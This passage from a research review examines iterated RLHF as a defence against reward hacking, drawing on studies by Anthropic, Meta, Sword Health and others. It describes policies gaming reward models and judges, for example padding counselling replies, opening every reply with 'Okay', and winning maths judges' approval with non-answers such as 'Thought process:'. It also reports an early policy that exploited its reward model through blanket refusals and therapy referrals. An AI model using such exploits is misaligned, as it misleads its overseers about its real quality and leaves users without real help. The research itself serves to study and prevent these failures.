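Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained without online data, but the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two more policies for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base data, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three parts. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the second policy.

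The newer data was therefore more useful than the same amount of base data, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly cycle. Half of the newer data came from rejection sampling, which requires one early reward model and no policy training. A third policy, trained only on base and rejection-sampling data, would have shown how much the online data added.

The two runs also differed in their policy training prompts, which came partly from the comparison data. The team thought its crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, so the later labels may have been better regardless of which model produced the replies.

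Crowdworkers also judged the result, so the comparison could not reveal errors they consistently made. They often preferred replies with broken web links, much like the raters in the library example. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

The paper's clearest example of policies exploiting the reward model came from harmlessness training earlier in the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Red-teamers had always chosen the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of good responses to harmful requests, and policies could easily score well by refusing.

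The team partly fixed this by training the policy on more helpfulness prompts, though traces of the habit remained. The weekly updates never directly addressed this exploit because the online data included no red-teaming comparisons.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale a year later. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open-weight chat models, reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, about 1.4 million in total, growing from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Over this period Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, each starting again from the base model. It collected comparisons on the latest version before training the next, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on kinds of reply it hasn't seen.

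The newest data carried far more weight at Meta than at Anthropic. The last four batches held 55% of all Meta's comparisons, and the first five held less than 10%. Meta also mixed in public preference data, partly hoping it would help prevent reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward).

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Reward model accuracy generally rose as the weekly data accumulated, and it had not levelled off by the end. The paper shows this trend only as a chart, but it gives figures for the final reward models, broken down by how strongly raters preferred the better reply:

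| Rater's judgement of the preferred reply | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Both reward models did little better than chance on near-ties. Near-ties became much more common in later batches, which Meta attributes to its policies producing two equally good replies more often. A reward model could therefore score lower on a new batch without having become worse. The rise in near-ties looks like search convergence, but raters would also see a near-tie if both replies had the same flaw.

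One of Meta's problems resembled the forgetting that critics of Dynabench had worried about. Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the best-scoring replies from the version before it. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. The forgetting came from the policy's training data, so keeping every old comparison for the reward model would not have prevented it.

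Meta also scored its policies with a second reward model, trained on a range of public data. This was a more independent check than Anthropic's because many of the labels came from other people, though Meta's main reward models had also used some public data. The scores from the main and second reward models had not diverged. *Llama 2* suggests that the regular updates may have helped, but this is only a guess without a run that kept the reward model fixed.

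Meta's own reward models may have overrated Llama 2 in comparisons with ChatGPT. Llama 2's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

### What developers have disclosed since 2025

Fresh human labels were too expensive for most projects outside the large companies. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) noted in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source projects still mostly trained on fixed data. They offered a method that replaces human raters with a preference model trained on public datasets. This makes frequent relabelling affordable, but it can't correct the preference model's own errors.

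The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI also replaced human raters in part of its training. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 evaluates its own responses. It generates several for each prompt and compares them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are there specifically to prevent reward hacking.

Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning, using the current policy's responses to tasks whose results a program can check. According to Kimi's launch page, this keeps improving the critic's accuracy on the latest policy. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks with no checkable answer.

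These updates are more frequent than Anthropic's or Meta's and use more objective labels, but the labels don't cover tasks where the critic has to rely on its own judgement. If the policy learns to write flowery prose because the critic overrates it, checking maths answers is unlikely to expose the problem. Better judgement on checkable tasks may still help elsewhere, but the lack of transfer in the twenty-round NLI study is a reason for caution.

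The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes the critic without giving its accuracy before and after the updates or comparing it with a critic that stayed fixed. It also doesn't report whether exploits returned after Moonshot suppressed them. Moonshot may track this privately, and one company's report can't establish what is normal in the industry.

Anthropic's and Meta's accounts of retraining both describe particular bad habits, but neither reports how often an old exploit appeared in each later policy. A developer could measure this by saving the prompts that exposed each exploit, running them on every new policy and having raters count the recurrences. Meta used a less specific check, in which raters compared each new model with the previous one during the next round of labelling. This could reveal a general decline, but it could miss the return of an old exploit if the new model was better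 overall.

Research from October 2026 also suggests that relabelling can fail if it starts too early. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes iterated RLHF as the usual defence against reward hacking, but an expensive one because each round needs new labels and another training run. The paper tests ways to correct a judge before training a policy against it, using a clinical note-writing task and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

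Reward hacking persisted when the labelled samples came from the original model, because they rarely included responses that the judge overrated. It decreased when the samples were drawn to include such responses. The paper calls the first kind of sample "on-policy", but these samples come from the model before it has trained against the judge. The result is therefore not evidence against relabelling a trained policy's output, and it is consistent with what Christiano and colleagues found in Atari games.

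Another new method, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), uses a separate language model to examine the policy's recent responses for signs of reward hacking and write penalties for what it finds. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. The policy could then relearn the old exploit before the system restores the penalty. A log of when each penalty was added, dropped and restored would show how often this happens.

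## Four rounds against a simulated rater

Anthropic and Meta each ran their weekly cycle once, so neither could say what would have happened with different data or a different starting policy. Wolf and colleagues could test this because they used small models and replaced the human raters with a gold reward model. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics card, plus about 18 hours of scoring afterwards. They repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

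The researchers scored each policy with both the reward model and the gold reward during training, and kept training well after the gold reward started to fall. This makes the study a fairly direct test of optimum convergence.

### The algorithm and the set-up

The algorithm starts with a fixed set of prompts, a policy that has already learned from example answers (the supervised checkpoint) and a reward model with an untrained output layer. Each round has eight steps:

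1. The latest policy writes two responses to every prompt. In round 1, this policy is the supervised checkpoint.
2. The gold reward model picks the better response in each pair.
3. Developers store the prompts, responses and choices as that round's dataset.
4. They combine the datasets collected so far into one training set.
5. They train a new reward model on it, starting from the same initial model every time.
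6. They combine the reward models trained so far into a single reward function.
7. They choose a starting point for the policy.
8. They train the policy against the reward function with PPO, and the result writes the responses in the next round.

Wolf and colleagues compared several options for steps 4, 6 and 7.

Both responses in a pair always come from the same policy. If every response the policy writes contains an exploit, that round's comparisons provide no direct evidence about it.

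The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. Much of the set-up came from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which had used it for a single round.

| Component | Size or setting |
|---|---|
| Policy | 410 million parameters |
| Reward models | 70 million or 160 million parameters |
| Gold reward model | 7 billion parameters |
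| New comparisons per round | One pair for each of 1,000 instructions |
| Policy training per round | 6,000 PPO steps |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.0001 |
| Evaluation | 2,000 unseen instructions, every 300 steps |

Every round appears to reuse the same 1,000 instructions, so later rounds add new responses but no new prompts. The KL penalty took only 0.02 points off the reward at a KL divergence of 200, so it did little to limit how far the policies could move in 6,000 steps.

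### How much four rounds helped

The best results came from pooling all the comparisons and restarting each policy from the supervised checkpoint. In round 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round 4, it stayed above zero even at high KL. The sign means little because a reward scale has no natural zero, but the later policies clearly avoided the collapse. The gold reward at a given KL also rose with each round, and the gap between the two scores narrowed.

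For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds. A small gap remained after four, whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose.

Anthropic's policies typically stayed below a KL of 100, so they may never have reached the range where iteration made the biggest difference here. But KL values from such different models aren't strictly comparable.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce "extremal Goodhart" but not "regressional Goodhart". Extremal Goodhart occurs when a policy produces responses unlike those the reward model has seen, and the usual link between score and quality breaks down. Regressional Goodhart occurs everywhere, because selecting the highest scores also selects responses whose scores were inflated by noise. The collapse at high KL looks like the extremal kind, and it went away. The remaining gap could be the regressional kind, but it might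 also be because the smaller reward models had only a hundredth of the gold model's parameters.

The slowdown after three rounds resembles the stall in Shirali and colleagues' theory but probably has a more ordinary cause. As in the twenty-round NLI study, each round adds proportionally less data. Pooling doubles the training set in round 2 but increases it by only a third in round 4. This can't fully explain the slowdown, because gains also shrank for methods that kept the training set at 1,000 comparisons.

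Four rounds may be too few for some problems. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used five pooled rounds with restarts, and an unwanted bias that the rater tended to favour did not fade until round 5. By then, quality was also improving more slowly.

### Pooling, sampling or replacing the data

By round 4, Wolf and colleagues had 4,000 comparisons from four policies. They tried training the reward model on all 4,000, on only the latest 1,000, and on 1,000 drawn equally from the four rounds.

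All three options did much better than round 1. Pooling did best from round 2 onwards, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sample did slightly better than the latest 1,000, and drawing it without repeated instructions helped a little more. The sample and the pool contain the same mix of policies, so the pool's advantage must come mainly from its size.

It is more surprising that the latest comparisons worked so well by themselves. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's responses might forget older errors, as critics of Dynabench had feared, or guide a new policy badly, as McKinney's learned rewards did. But it did better than round 1's reward model, perhaps because the responses it was trained on weren't too different from the later policy's.

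Pooling also seems to work in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on repeatedly retraining deployed chat models, reports the accuracy of successive reward models on each batch of comparisons. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch, with no serious forgetting of older ones. But on batches collected later, where guessing would give 50%, the reward models were right only about 55–60% of the time, or 50–55% for comparisons from interactive chats. New batches also did little to improve accuracy on old ones. Similarly, in ANLI, most of what a model learned from one round applied only to that round.

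### Combining reward models

After four rounds, developers have four reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model.

Suppose only the newest reward model overrates a certain kind of response, by four points. Averaging the four scores cuts the error to one point, and taking the lowest score removes it. Neither method helps with a response that all four models overrate by the same amount.

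With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model alone, and none matched pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot and came close to pooling by round 4. Combining the smaller models may have helped less because they shared more errors, which combining can't correct.

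Both methods require running every reward model on each response during policy training. Pooling needs only one reward model, but training that model takes longer each round.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting from the supervised checkpoint discards all the policy training done so far. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the last policy. They also tried a compromise called LITI, which averages the last policy's parameters with those it had started from.

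Restarting the policy each round was the safest option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round 2 and didn't recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Restarted policies improved every round, even though their comparisons were sampled in the same way. Wolf and colleagues think the long training made the continued policies' responses less varied, which left reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reinforce.

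LITI improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It also didn't match restarting within four rounds, although Wolf and colleagues think it might with more.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' formula for iterated RLHF, in which each round starts where the last one ended. The large gains in that formula depend on stopping each round when the gold reward peaks, and the policies here trained for 6,000 steps whether or not the gold reward had already fallen.

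Continuing to train the same policy can work if the reward model is robust enough. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert rater and another copy of Qwen3-8B as the reward model. They kept training the same policy and updated the reward model every few hundred steps.

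One reward model learned to reproduce the expert's written critiques as well as its scores. With enough data, training against this model improved the policy as much as training directly on the expert's scores. Another reward model learned only the scores, from the same amount of data, and the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every round. After each update, this reward model agreed with the expert again on the policy's current stories, but the policy soon exploited it again. The scores aren't enough to tell whether the policy used the same exploit or a new one.

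Ye and Benton also trained new policies from scratch against the reward models from different rounds. The reward models from rounds 2 and 3 produced the full improvement, but the one from round 1 did not. All three had agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original policy's, so a test on those stories would have missed the difference. This supports the main result in Wolf and colleagues' study with a policy about twenty times larger. However, the later reward models had also trained on more data.

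A continued policy can fail even when the reward model is nearly up to date. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated the reward model after every 64 comparisons, but with the standard policy update, performance still eventually collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, which suggests that the policy update was at least partly responsible.

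### Maximum mean discrepancy

Average scores can hide disagreements between the reward model and the gold model about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on what a policy learns. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the two models' full score distributions, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that merely using a different scale wouldn't count as a disagreement. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two scores from the reward model, and $g$ and $g'$ two from the gold model. Then

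$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $k$ measures the similarity of two scores, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms give the average similarity of scores from the same model, and the last uses the average similarity of scores from different models. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

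With pooled data and restarts, the MMD fell early in policy training and rose again at high KL, most quickly in round 1. This is probably because a reward model is most accurate on the kinds of response it was trained on. A restarted policy first moves towards the previous policy's responses, which the reward model was trained on. It then moves past them, and the reward model has to extrapolate again. Retraining extends the range over which the scores are reliable, but a policy can still leave that range with enough training.

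The MMD ignores which response got which score. If the gold model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite. A low MMD therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD in round 4, but the resulting policies earned less gold reward than those from the pooled version.

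### Why convergence isn't guaranteed

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeating the process indefinitely would produce a stable reward model. They drew on performative prediction, a theory of models that affect the data they will later be tested on. In this theory, a reward model is stable if developers can train a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's responses and get the same reward model back.

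A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The training loss must be smooth, and it must be strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with one lowest point. A small change in the reward model must also cause only a small change in the policy's responses.

Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails. With a KL penalty of 0.0001, changing a score by a thousandth of a point can transform the optimal policy, although training stops far short of that optimum. The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex either.

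Retraining might still converge without these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A stronger KL penalty would make the policy less sensitive to small changes in score, but would also keep it closer to its starting point. Even a stable reward model could be wrong if it had learned the rater's mistakes.

### What the simulated rater leaves out

The rater in this study can't be wrong, because the gold reward model both labels the comparisons and defines true quality. The experiment can therefore detect exploits of the reward model but not of the rater. If a policy exploited a weakness in the gold model, its score would rise and the exploit would count as an improvement. A problem like the library chatbot's made-up references, which its raters never checked, could not show up.

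The gold model also scores by the same standard every time, whereas Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. The results probably show what retraining can achieve with an ideal rater. If so, the gap after four rounds is more worrying, since bad labels can't have caused it.

The scores show how much overoptimisation remained but not what form it took. A small gap in every round could come from one persistent exploit or from a new one each time. To tell which, someone would have to identify the exploits in each round's responses and look for them in later rounds.

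The models were also very small. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size didn't affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But that finding came from a single round, and a more capable policy might find exploits that a 410-million-parameter model can't.

### Fresh samples or more samples

By round 4, the pooled reward model had trained on four times as many comparisons as in round 1. Gao and colleagues had already shown that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation even without iteration, so fresh samples might explain little of the improvement.

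The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons partly controls for the amount of training data. Its reward model had no more data than round 1's, yet it did much better. But Wolf and colleagues ran this version with only four seeds, and the earlier comparisons still influenced it indirectly by shaping the policy that wrote the latest responses.

For a full control, developers would collect 4,000 comparisons at once, four for each of the 1,000 instructions, all between responses from the supervised checkpoint. They would train one reward model on these comparisons, train one policy against it, and compare that policy with the one from round 4. If the round 4 policy was still better, the advantage would have to come from the fresh samples.

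Earlier studies had run similar experiments. Bai and colleagues compared datasets of equal size using human raters, though only part of their newer data came from RLHF policies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used a gold reward and DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Further rounds with fresh samples gave a higher gold reward at a given KL than offline training, although the offline run used more of the original data than the first round did.

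Results from DPO need careful interpretation, because repeating the process can help even without new labels from a rater. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a preference model on a fixed set of comparisons and used it to label fresh samples from the policy over three rounds. This produced better policies than applying DPO directly to the original comparisons. They attribute much of the gain to the separate preference model, which judged new responses more accurately than the preferences implicit in a DPO policy. Having a separate model can't explain the improvement in Wolf and colleagues' study, because every round had a separate reward model, including the first.

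Asghari and colleagues later ran the missing control on a much larger scale, with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the offline version, all the comparisons used responses from the initial model. In the periodic version, the team retrained the reward model and policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far. The new policy then wrote the next batch of responses. The periodic version is essentially the same as the best-performing version in the four-round study.

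The periodic version did much better than the offline one with the same number of comparisons. At least with a simulated rater, then, the benefit of fresh samples doesn't come only from having more data.

Choosing which responses to compare helped even more. Asghari and colleagues' most efficient method updated the models continuously and selected the pairs on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000. This method uses what the reward model has already learned, so it avoids the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found for pairs picked without that knowledge.

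However, Asghari and colleagues report win rates against the initial model and, for the offline and periodic versions, use the best checkpoint from each policy training run. Their results show how good a policy each version can produce, but not what happens if training continues past the best checkpoint. They also don't establish how much of the improvement at high KL in Wolf and colleagues' study came from fresh samples and how much from extra data. Plotting gold reward against KL for the offline and periodic versions, including checkpoints after the best one, would help to separate the two.

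## A counselling reward model retrained on the exploits found

The simulated-rater studies measured how far policies overoptimised, but they didn't list each policy's exploits and check for them in the next round. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at Sword Health, a digital health company, came close to doing so in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They listed the habits that a counselling reward model overrated, retrained the model on examples of those habits, and trained a policy against the new version.

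### The policy and the outside measure

The policy read a conversation between a counsellor and a patient and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The team started from a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, that they had fine-tuned for clinical use. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real, anonymised conversations. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 30,000 preference examples from clinical psychologists.

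Training lasted 200 steps. At each step the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. The algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforced the replies that scored above the average of their group of 16.

Counselling has no gold reward, so the team used *MindEval* as an outside measure. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) built this test with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed backstory, the model under test plays the counsellor, and a third model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on each of five axes. The overall score is the mean of the five ratings.

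Pombal's team also had four psychologists rate 60 of these conversations. When two models had talked to the same simulated patient, pairs of psychologists agreed on which model had done better 53–76% of the time, where chance is 50%. The judge model agreed with individual psychologists 56–77% of the time, about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other. The simulated patients were also unrealistically open and quick to accept suggestions.

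Baldo and colleagues used a cheaper model, GLM 5.2, as both patient and judge. Three of the five researchers had also worked on MindEval. The test is therefore separate from the reward model, but it isn't independent of the company.

### How the policy exploited the reward model

The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising. The peak is partly luck, since it is the highest of several noisy measurements, but two other judge models' ratings of the same conversations also peaked early and then declined.

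About half of the fall came from one axis, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Its score dropped from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 over the last quarter of training. The other four axes each fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

By the end, about 60% of replies to held-out prompts opened with "Okay", up from almost none. The replies had also become longer. When one patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the policy answered with a recap of the patient's week, some encouragement, a reminder about a family brunch, three suggested exercises and two questions.

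"Okay" is a fine way to open one reply, but it becomes an exploit when the policy opens every reply with it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that repetition. If it scores one opener even slightly higher than the others, training will keep making that opener more common.

The team also tested whether longer conversations would help. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could now, in principle, penalise a repeated opener. MindEval scores still rose and then fell as the reward score climbed.

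### Penalties written during training

The team's own remedy leaves the reward model alone and has GLM 5.2 write the evolving penalties. Every five steps it reads 32 recent replies, marked to show which ones the reward model favoured, and can add one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every reply against all the active penalties, and the policy receives

$$r_t(x,y) = R(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y)$$

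where $n_t(x,y)$ is the number of active penalties that the reply triggers at step $t$.

With penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. The reward model's own score averaged 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without them over the last quarter of training. The natural communication axis improved most, averaging 3.66 late in training with penalties and 2.52 without them.

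GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, so its scores could have favoured its own preferences. However, the advantage was just as large with one of the two other judges and larger with the other. The method also helped in creative writing, where the unpenalised policy had come to use the word "galactic" in almost every story.

The penalties reduced the habits but did not eliminate them. On average, replies from the unpenalised policy triggered more than four of the 20 counselling penalties, while replies from the penalised policy triggered fewer than two. The unpenalised policy's average was almost three times what it had been at the start of training. "Okay" spread as it had before until a penalty covered it, because the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared.

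Old habits rarely seem to have returned after the system dropped the penalties against them. Of the 35 penalties across the two tasks, the training log records only one that the system had to restore, against overlong stories. Habits may have returned more often than this, since GLM 5.2 could describe a returning habit in new words and the log would count it as a new penalty.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the idea further with a system that can revise the criteria, how each one is scored and how the scores are combined during training. They found that in writing and role-play, even a comprehensive reward became unreliable if it stayed fixed. The policy exploited it, and as the policy improved, its responses also bunched together in a narrow range of scores, so the reward could barely distinguish them.

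### Retraining on 15,000 new pairs

Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties to attempt a more permanent repair. They took replies that policies had written during training and paired replies to the same prompt. In each pair, the "better" reply triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the "worse" reply triggered at least one penalty.

This produced about 15,000 pairs. The team added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, so a third of the new training set targeted known exploits. Pooling old and new data this way had worked best in the four-round simulation.

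Accuracy on the reward model's test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so the extra pairs did not harm its general judgement. Test accuracy is a poor measure of how the model handles the exploits, though, because a test set of ordinary comparisons probably contains few replies that show them. Wen and colleagues had already found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

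The team then trained a policy against the new reward model, and again the MindEval score improved at first and then declined while the reward score kept rising. The result appears only as a chart, without a peak or final score, so it is hard to tell whether the second decline was milder than the first. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gap narrowed with each round but never closed, and the same could be true here.

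### Comparing the lists of exploits

The team reran the penalty method with the retrained reward model to see what that model overrated. This run produced 15 penalties, which the paper describes as mostly different from the original 20. The titles are mostly different, but the descriptions overlap a good deal.

The table groups the penalties by the habit they describe. It includes the 13 penalties from the multi-turn experiment, which used the original reward model, to show how much two lists can differ without retraining. The grouping is approximate because some penalties fit more than one row.

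| Habit | Original reward model | Original, multi-turn | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining at length why a topic or exercise matters | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeating the patient's words back | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asking several questions at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Offering a menu of options | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading more into the patient's words than they said | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Padding with hypotheticals | 1 | 0 | 1 |
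| Giving overly detailed instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging and needless reassurance | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Commenting on the conversation itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Praising the patient's insight | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Curt or formulaic endings | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **13** | **15** |

Ten of the 15 penalties from the retrained reward model describe habits that were already on the first list, and one has the same title, "Stacked multi-part questions". The pairs had been designed to remove these habits, so retraining seems more likely to have partly fixed them than to have replaced them with new ones.

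The second list omits the first list's penalties for hedging, reassurance, casual openers such as "Okay", and excessive dashes, and it has one penalty for unrequested explanations instead of five.

The other five penalties are for habits missing from the first list. One is for telling patients that their observations are "really useful", and two are for endings such as "Night." and "Talk soon." Another is for asking what a patient noticed during an exercise they haven't tried yet, and the last is for vague questions about what is "showing up" for the patient.

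These are the best candidates for relocation, but praise and formulaic endings also appeared in the multi-turn list. The original reward model may already have overrated them, with other exploits crowding them out in the first run.

One-word endings are a stronger case. Most of the penalties on the first list are for some form of padding, so the new pairs probably trained the reward model to score shorter replies higher, and the policy may then have made its replies too short. The penalties themselves are a less likely cause, because the penalty for excessive brevity was the second added to the new run, when at most one other was in force. If this explanation is right, the one-word endings are the same kind of reversal that Gururangan and colleagues foresaw when they considered deleting contradictions containing "no".

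The lists also depend on how GLM 5.2 searched. Its instructions include length, stacked questions, and formulaic openers and closers as typical things to look for, which may be why stacked questions turn up every time. The team also corrected the filter for proposed penalties before the second list.

The team could avoid most of these problems by training a policy on the retrained reward model without penalties and counting how often it showed each of the 20 original habits. They report this count for the first unpenalised policy but not for the second. Without the second count, the experiment establishes that overoptimisation returned but only suggests how much of it took a new form.

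### Pairs that no clinician chose

The experiment also covers only one retraining of one reward model in one domain. It differs from a normal round of iterated RLHF because no psychologist compared the new pairs. The penalties and the original reward model's own scores determined which reply was better.

Using the old scores may have reinforced exploits that weren't on the list. Suppose the original reward model overrated praise. Replies with praise would be more likely to score above the 75th percentile, and with no penalty for praise, they would often end up as the "better" reply. The retrained reward model would learn to score praise even higher. Clinicians relabelling the same replies could have caught this, provided they didn't overrate praise too.

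Some labels may have been wrong. A reply that asks two questions can be more helpful than a bland reply that asks one, but the procedure would always mark the reply with two questions as worse.

Retraining on automatically labelled exploits has worked better elsewhere. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to attack a reward model by writing responses that this model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. They paired these with ordinary responses, added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies could then train against the reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality suffered.

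The type of exploit probably explains much of the difference. The attacks on three leading reward models included responses that just repeated the prompt, had gibberish in the middle or lacked punctuation. Such responses are always bad, so a program can safely label them, but many of the counselling habits are harmful only when overused.

Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 pairs made policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too alike. The counselling team added 15 times as many. Even the successful version from Bukharin and colleagues only postponed the damage in ordinary policy training, and their attack could not find exploits that both reward models shared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that repaired rewards mostly held up when researchers trained new policies on them in simulated control tasks.

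### Predicting the next exploit

If closing one exploit leads to another, it would help to know which one comes next. Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), using language models that judge answers to maths problems. These judges are given the correct answer, yet some accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

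A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. For each pattern $f$, Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates that they can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure}_f = N \times \hat{p}_f \times \mathrm{FPR}_f$$

Here $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $\mathrm{FPR}_f$, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. $N$, the number of responses per training step, was 256. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

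In one run, the policy claimed in 2.13% of its responses that advanced analysis had shown its answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern, a claim that the answer followed from some theorem, 90% of the time, but this appeared in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, even though the judge accepted the second much more often when it appeared.

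The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns naturally. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted 14 of them in its fine-tuning data, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and rotated the amounts across three starting policies. They used seven judges across 36 training runs, including three control runs with nothing planted. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

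The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone correctly predicted the first exploit in six of these runs, and the policy's own tendency alone did so in two. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted both the first exploit and the range of steps in which it would take hold.

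Four more runs simulated a repair by automatically rejecting one pattern. Two blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which didn't change the outcome because the policy had been exploiting something else. The other two blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. In those two runs, the policy began exploiting a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

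These last two runs are cleaner examples of relocation than the counselling experiment, because the policy, the judge and everything else stayed the same. In one run, the new exploit was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern never became common. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so the pattern offered little advantage.

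Exposure was less useful for explaining what happened after the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern later took hold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once almost every response uses the same pattern, the policy can improve its reward only by finding one that works more reliably, so how often the starting policy used each pattern matters much less.

The same reasoning applies loosely to a counselling reward model, which gives a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting a reply. Suppose a policy asks several questions in 10% of its replies, which the reward model overrates by 0.6 points, and praises the patient in 5%, which it overrates by 0.8. Multiplying frequency by overrating gives 0.06 for multiple questions and 0.04 for praise, so multiple questions should spread first. If retraining cuts their overrating to 0.1, their product falls to 0.01,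 and praise then has the larger product even though its overrating hasn't changed.

On this view, a new exploit may already have ranked next before retraining, rather than being a side effect of it. Developers could estimate these products for every habit they know about before training a new policy, but they would miss any they don't know about. Lyu and colleagues had the same limitation, since they tracked only 14 known patterns. Their evidence also comes from one small policy with mostly artificial habits.

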